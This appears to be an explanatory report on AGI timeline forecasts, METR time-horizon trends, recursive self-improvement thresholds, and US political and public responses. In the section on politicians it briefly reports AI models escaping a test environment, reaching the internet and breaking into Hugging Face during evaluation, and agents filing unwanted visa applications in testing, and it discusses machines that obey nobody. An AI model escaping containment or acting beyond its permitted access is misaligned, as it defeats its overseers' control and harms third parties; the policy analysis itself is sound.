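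### The forecasts and their definitions

Most of the earliest dates in the table refer to the automation of AI research.

| Who | When | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best humans working without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
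| thezvi | November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Under 50% for 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research and development with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Pachocki | 2026 | Fully automated research system | By 2028 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | By early 2027 |
| Redwood Research | 2025 | A more precise version of Anthropic's prediction | About 6% by early 2027 |
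| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | Four tests, including a video game | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | Harder tests, including robotic assembly | Median October 2032 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that can do an employee's work | About a decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
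| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, related question | October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 10% by 2037; 50% by 2116 |
| AAAI, 475 researchers | Published March 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% think it unlikely or very unlikely; no date |

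A minister can't tell from the medians in the table, or from Vera and Tom's, how likely AGI is before the next election. Clark and the AI Futures Project give probabilities for the next two years, but mostly for AI that does AI research. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 10% chance that machines will be able to do everything by 2027, but they answered before most of the systems now in use existed.

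## Why do expert forecasts differ by decades?

The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, while respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human occupation by 2116. Part of that gap comes from the wording of the questions. The rest comes from disagreements, mainly over how long recent trends will last and whether AI can speed up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating.

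### What the question asks

The same survey gave 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do all occupations, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier the gap was 104 years. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 seems to have led experts to move both dates earlier, but the dates are still inconsistent. The gap comes from how people read the questions, so better evidence about machines will probably not close it.

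People also mix up definitions when they repeat a forecast. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues correctly attach the 2047 date to machines that outperform people at every task. In another, they attach it to an older and much easier definition, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". An official who read only the second passage would wrongly think the 2047 forecast was for these less capable machines.

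The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem when it asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected, as *Introducing LEAP* records. An average of 23% could mean that every panellist is sure about a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid, in which case the chance that most of them will do so is close to zero. It could also mean that every panellist sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid.

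Even when a survey question is well worded, the resulting forecast can depend on how the analyst processes the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a curve to them. If a respondent says 5% by 2033, 15% by 2043 and 35% by 2073, the year by which they would give 50% is later than any they mentioned, so it depends on which curve the analyst chose. Very late dates such as 2116 are especially sensitive to that choice.

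### From 16 hours to a working month

Forecasters who expect AGI soon often start with METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as:

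P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and P(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which P(t) is one half, and k determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58 and a success rate of about one third on tasks that take a person 16 hours.

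GPT-5 had a 50% success rate at its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied by task. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole period. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated it at about four months.

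In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was:

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

The model's 80% horizon was only about three hours. From there, a working month is 5.8 doublings away. Counting from 8 May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, a horizon of one working month arrives on these dates:

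| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | March 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3 hours at 80% success | October 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The dates are more than two years apart, although they concern the same model and the same length of task. Results from new models will help establish the doubling time, but choosing between a 50% and an 80% success rate means defining how often a machine must succeed before it counts as able to do a month's work.

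METR warns that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite", and the whole first row of the table is above that level. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, so a few unusual tasks can change the result a lot.

Critics had raised this problem before. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could improve its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps by accident. One reader replied that the trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the trend but a weaker defence of the latest measurement, where an extrapolation starts.

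Errors in the starting point change the forecast date relatively little. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for uncertain human task times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Making up a 30% reduction takes about half a doubling, which delays the date by six weeks to a little over three months.

A machine with a one-month horizon would still not be AGI under most definitions. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and its estimates of how long they take people are closer to a new hire's times than to those of someone who knows the project. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. If those horizons also doubled every four months,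 they would trail the software horizons by about two years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study showed little about when AI could replace most workers, and this is still true although progress has since sped up.

A forecaster who starts with ordinary office work sees a different trend. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and over 70% by late 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time, at a quality the researchers call "minimally sufficient".

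These models reached a useful level earlier than METR's figures suggest, since o3 had a 50% horizon of only about 110 minutes in 2025. But their success rate is rising steadily, without the sudden jumps many people expect. The results fit a gradual change in office work around 2030 better than a sudden one in 2027.

### Can AI research sustain itself?

The dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that progress will speed up as AI does more of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated in September how strong this effect would have to be for the acceleration to continue by itself, without more people or computers. They derived this condition:

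return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been tripling each year. The last term is about 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to raise a laboratory's research productivity by about 15%.

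Cunningham and colleagues estimated that engineers' productivity actually rose by at most 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers' figure was very likely too high. They concluded that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining but that the effect was getting stronger.

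The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He thought the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the difference could come from how far one trusts what engineers say about their productivity gains. If AI had made them only 1.5 times as productive, the gain per point would be 2.6%, and by Cunningham and colleagues' method the effect would need to be about six times stronger.

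The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With everything else unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Most of the figures needed to determine the threshold are unpublished.

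Anthropic's measurements have changed quickly. In September the company found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's November study estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Unreleased models account for much of the increase from 1.7 to 1.9. Naam's argument that there was no sign of an acceleration was defensible for anyone who could see only public models, but it is much harder to defend now.

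METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it was less sure how large the acceleration was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

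Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. To gain 15% per point over the 16 points to Opus 4.8, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive, which is less than they reported. However, the internal model surely scores higher than Opus 4.8, and a lead of only two points would raise the requirement to 12 times.

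METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and its own 2025 experiment gives it reason to distrust such reports. Experienced programmers in that experiment were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A laboratory also speeds up less than its individual employees do, because much of its research is waiting for experiments.

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold much like the one for an epidemic, which grows only if each patient infects more than one other person. If each improvement in AI leads to another half its size, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. If each improvement leads to one 1.1 times its size, the total grows without limit, but the first three improvements are only 1, 1.1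 and 1.21, so a self-sustaining process can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

Experts who agree on all these definitions still disagree about the facts. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* in Noahpinion, the sceptics include the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who argue that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years. The economists' argument has a longer track record behind it, since researchers in fields from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more effort to maintain the same rate of progress.

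### What could slow it down

A shortage of computing power is the most direct constraint. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a laboratory gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to test their ideas. Local opposition also hinders construction, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

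If such limits stretched the doubling time of the horizons to two years, the 5.8 doublings from three hours to a working month would take until the end of 2037. Forecasts that assume such a lasting slowdown can differ from those that don't by a decade or more, whereas the choices in the table separate forecasts by about two years. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

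Messy work may also slow progress. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Software can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. Cunningham and colleagues think progress may therefore speed up in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, well before it does in the broad abilities that most jobs require. If they are right, a forecast of automated AI research in 2027 could be correct even if AGI takes much longer.

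Some researchers think AGI will require a new method. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that today's models need far more examples than people do to learn something. This is a smaller problem where a computer can generate the examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but a program can't practise nursing or diplomacy that way. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of good, public, human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Whether AI can invent a more efficient way of learning without human help is one of the main factual disagreements behind the different dates.

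Slow adoption explains differences mostly between forecasters who define AGI's arrival differently, some by when a laboratory has a capable machine and others by when it affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity after they began to adopt it. In a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. These findings are good reasons to expect late economic effects, but they are weak evidence about when a laboratory will have a capable machine. Slow adoption matters to the laboratory date mainly because companies need revenue from customers to pay for the next generation of chips.

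Experts who agree about the technology and the definitions can still give different dates, because a deliberate pause would be a political decision and they may disagree about whether it will happen. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September to slow development, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The AI Futures Project assumes no such slowdown in its forecasts.

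### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many predictions of human-level machines have failed, including Herbert Simon's that machines would do any human work by 1985. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, cited by Sarma and colleagues, analyzed 95 predictions and found that experts did no better than non-experts and that expert predictions resembled the ones that had already failed. People tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, although this finding rests on a small set of predictions. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, so his prediction still has about four years to come true.

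Recent forecasts of particular achievements, by contrast, have been too cautious. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most confident quarter of the experts said 81%, and the least confident quarter said 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so if the November proof holds, AI helped to solve one about 14 years before 2040. Few people who answered 30% can have expected a solution within about a year, though a single early success does not prove their estimate wrong.

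The 2023 survey of AI researchers also produced forecasts that look too slow for some practical tasks. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Models that succeed half the time at 16-hour software tasks can probably do this already. Specialists who follow the field closely have underestimated progress too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

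The median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2030 in 2025, then rose to about 2033 by early 2026 and stood at October 2032 in July. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median of about 2050. Analysts who put newer data into models of this type get about 2030. Such models are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but their dates are unreliable because they can move by 20 years in six years.

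*AI 2027* looked too fast in January 2026, when news outlets reported that its lead author expected later dates. By November, thezvi reports, the group had calculated that, if METR is right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison covers only the speed of AI research. Many of the scenario's other predictions, including superintelligence, are for dates still to come.

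Recent experience is a good reason to expect AI to pass the next benchmark sooner than most forecasters think. It is a weaker reason to expect AGI soon, because the people who made the failed predictions had also seen machines improve quickly at particular tasks. Discussion does not seem to settle the matter either, since superforecasters and specialists in one tournament still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months of organised discussion. Track records can't show whose judgement to trust, because no AGI forecast has yet come true.

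## What do American politicians conclude from the forecasts?

American politicians who expect very powerful AI soon have drawn opposite conclusions. Some want the United States to build it before China does, and others want to make building it a crime. They seldom cite a median year or a probability. They tend to say that AI smarter than people could come soon, without saying whose forecast they have in mind.

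### From a proposed Manhattan Project to a resignation

The proposal to race to AGI came first, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the top recommendation of the 32 in the commission's report of 19 November 2024 was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Critics replied that the commission had little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

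The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine as good as an ordinary adult could meet the first half of that definition, while the second half is closer to superintelligence. The commission wanted Congress to fund AGI, but some members of Congress now support the Sanders-Casar bill, which would make building a machine that met the second half a crime punishable by prison.

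Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, was slightly more cautious when he spoke to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025. He wasn't sure that within about four years there would be a machine able to do almost any mental task a person can, but he expected something like it.

By 2026 members of Congress were asking about extinction themselves. The Associated Press reported that at a House roundtable in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the people in the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund serious research on AI safety.

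On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

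Legislators cannot get a forecast for the next two years from either Coxon's sentence or Geoffrey Hinton's warning. Coxon's sentence has a deadline but no probability, so it could have been written by someone who saw a 2% chance of extinction by 2030 or someone who saw an 80% chance. Sanders quotes Hinton as giving a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 15% chance would be about one percentage point for each two-year Congress, but Hinton may not think the risk is spread evenly.

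On 12 September Dario Amodei argued in an essay that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. As The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports, OpenAI had already disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Anthropic had reported a similar incident.

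Two Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and White House AI adviser David Sacks, shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that warn about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision was his own.

### Win the race

President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, treat AI as a contest with China. Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who now leads Trump's AI policy, likewise said in an interview that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

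The administration has acted on this view. In a June memo, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

Trump has called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He has also repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He therefore shares the AI labs' high expectations for AI but rejects their predictions of danger.

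The case for racing depends on how fast AI improves as well as how powerful it becomes. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a country six months ahead would have models that can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's (2^(6/4)). That lead is valuable, but the rival would reach the same level six months later. If AI research becomes self-sustaining, the leader could gain more ground every month, and being first might permanently decide the race. If progress slows, as Toby Ord expects, a lead of a few months will matter less. Clayton's argument is therefore strongest if one accepts a forecast like the AI Futures Project's for 2027.

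The same forecast supports the best objection to racing. If machines design their successors faster than people can check them, the winner may be unable to control what it has built. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump could reply that a dangerous machine would be worse in Chinese hands, which would be true if the machine obeyed whoever built it. But it would hardly matter which country first built a machine that obeyed nobody.

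### Ban superintelligence and pause

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a regulator has written safety rules. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has co-sponsored it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has his own version, which would also ban recursive self-improvement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Khanna plans another bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place.

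The proposals from El-Sayed and Khanna fit the published forecasts better than a ban on superintelligence alone. The earliest forecast dates, 2027 and 2028, are mostly for AI that does AI research, so a law triggered only when a machine surpasses people in most domains might apply too late.

Sanders has become more specific about timing. In his earlier op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he warned that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in control of the planet "in the not-so-distant future". He added that Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people, which fits almost any date. In his Senate speech on 2 December 2026, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he claimed that "most scientists believe" this could happen in the very near future.

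Whether Sanders is right depends on what he meant by "could". The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, on average, a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, so they do believe it could happen by then. But their 50% date was 2047, so the surveys do not support him if he meant that most scientists expect it very soon.

Sanders's main argument doesn't depend on most scientists agreeing with him. He told the Senate that his critics might be right and AI might turn out well, but that he "would rather be safe than sorry". If everyone could die, even a small chance of that in the next few years could justify an expensive precaution. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The two sponsors also point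 out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards.

People who want to race can also say they would rather be safe than sorry, because they see making sure that China does not get superintelligence first as the precaution. If the closest foreign laboratory is six months behind, a pause that binds only Americans delays superintelligence by perhaps six months, and then a foreign laboratory builds it first. The bill tries to address this objection by making it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. But arms agreements usually take years, and if superintelligence could arrive in 2027, there is little time to negotiate one.

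People on both sides think that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten a country or the species, but they disagree about whether its makers can control it and whether China would stop if America did. When Sanders wrote to the companies in August to demand a pause, he quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", Common Dreams reported. The head of the CIA serves a president who wants to go faster. Musk, who runs an AI company, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and according to Sanders he has said that humans are unlikely to still be in control of AI in ten years.

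A ban would also do little to address one of Sanders's own concerns, job losses. His office warned in October 2025 that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). A machine as capable as an ordinary office worker could replace many people without exceeding them in most domains, so it would remain legal.

### Test before release

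In the same speech, Sanders compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Health departments inspect restaurants and close the dangerous ones, but they don't ban cooking, so the comparison fits a third group of politicians better than it fits him.

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is working on a Senate bill that would require developers to test their models with government experts, mainly to check whether the models could aid nuclear or biological threats. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes to make progress on it with her and has said of the dangers, "This is scary stuff." The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants the National Institute of Standards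 and Technology to lead the testing. Khanna, who also supports the ban, has called for an agency like the ones that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft.

These proposals barely depend on AGI timelines. A model can help someone make a pathogen whether AGI is two years away or 50, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. Gary Marcus made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. This is probably why testing appeals to both Cruz and Klobuchar, even though they would be unlikely to agree on when AGI will arrive.

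Testing before release can still come too late. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was evaluating them. If the main danger comes from models that a laboratory uses privately for its own research, an inspection shortly before public launch would happen after the danger had begun. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this because its emergency power also covers a developer's internal use of a model.

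Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to tell why they do what they do. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not finding one is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

### Do not legislate in haste

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, answered Coxon's warning by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and called for deliberate and prudent policymaking. A senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." According to Solender, this lawmaker thought people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their credibility.

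That view is somewhat understandable, because people have confidently predicted dates for AGI since the 1960s, and those dates have passed without it. Laws written in a hurry are also often badly drafted. In September the House had four legislative days left before the election, and the sponsors of the superintelligence ban changed its central test within three weeks of announcing it.

Cautious politicians can still act on AI. Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. A kill switch would be useful whenever AGI arrives, and a law requiring one is easier to write than a definition of superintelligence. The anonymous Democrat supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would "be a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to learn the subject in depth.

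But the risk of waiting depends on the forecast. The next Congress will sit from January 2027 to January 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it. Even a fifth of that would be 7–13%, which is high for something that could change who governs the country. Two more years of study would be much less risky in the eyes of someone who shares the Forecasting Research Institute panel's expectations.

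At the April roundtable, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, doubted that Congress would ever write sensible rules. He imagined members looking up after ten years to find "the house is on fire".

### Voluntary reviews, an accord and a task force

The White House has so far relied mostly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 it issued an order telling agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In early August it introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. The Straits Times reported in September that its terms were still unclear and that people in the industry doubted its force. A developer that expected to fail the review could presumably skip it.

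The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, though Trump called its commitments "morally binding". He signed it with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking "in unintended ways".

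The accord would help against accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it does not limit how capable a system may be, which is what Sanders and Trump disagree about. If a company set out to build a superintelligence and succeeded, an auditor could report that the system was working as intended.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Clayton, on 4 October, five days after he renamed AI "super intelligence". The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

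The White House published few details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that other media had reported. The charter covers risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. The Force must consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. It must also examine the possible harm from too much regulation.

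The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Counted from 4 October, that period ends around 31 January 2027. The Pentagon's committee must send Congress its forecast of the path to AGI by that same date. Only the committee is required by law to forecast anything about AGI.

Clayton's language has been tougher than the accord's. In an October interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), he said that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that companies are responsible if their products hack a website. He said the Force was considering mandatory reports from developers because of cases like that of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He also wanted to avoid "holding people back".

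Trahan objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, which is a fair criticism because a president can create and dissolve it by himself. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wondered whether the Force would produce real protection or only publicity. The report at the end of January will be the first good evidence of which it produces.

### What voters want

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a September poll of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In February, 63% had told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew reported 16% as "not sure", while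 the three AP-NORC answers covered nearly everyone, so the similar figures don't show that the events between the polls left opinion unchanged.

| Answer | Pew, February | Pew, without "not sure" | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 75% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 23% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | | |

Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was higher in February. Worry may have fallen, or people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have given AP-NORC one of the other answers. The polls show that a clear majority wants AI to move more slowly, but not whether that majority has grown.

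Democrats and Republicans may now disagree more about the pace of AI. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Trump's attacks on the idea of slowing down might explain the drop among Republicans, but it might also reflect the change of pollster, since different pollsters often get different results.

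Voters want safety and also want to beat China. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can slow down and still beat China only if China slows down too or the American lead is large enough to absorb the delay.

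In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Johnson's argument seems to persuade fewer voters than Trump might hope, but these polls don't show majority support for Sanders's pause either.

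The evidence on superintelligence itself is older. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans in which 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned the survey, and few respondents can have thought about the subject for long. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported a recent Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

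These results don't show when people expect AGI to arrive. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of its effect on schools, wages or electricity bills, and have no opinion on AGI timelines. The most quoted number from the midterm elections has the same problem. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but they do not name the pollster or give the sample size. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% could include both voters who opposed a data centre near their home and voters who feared that AI would cause human extinction.

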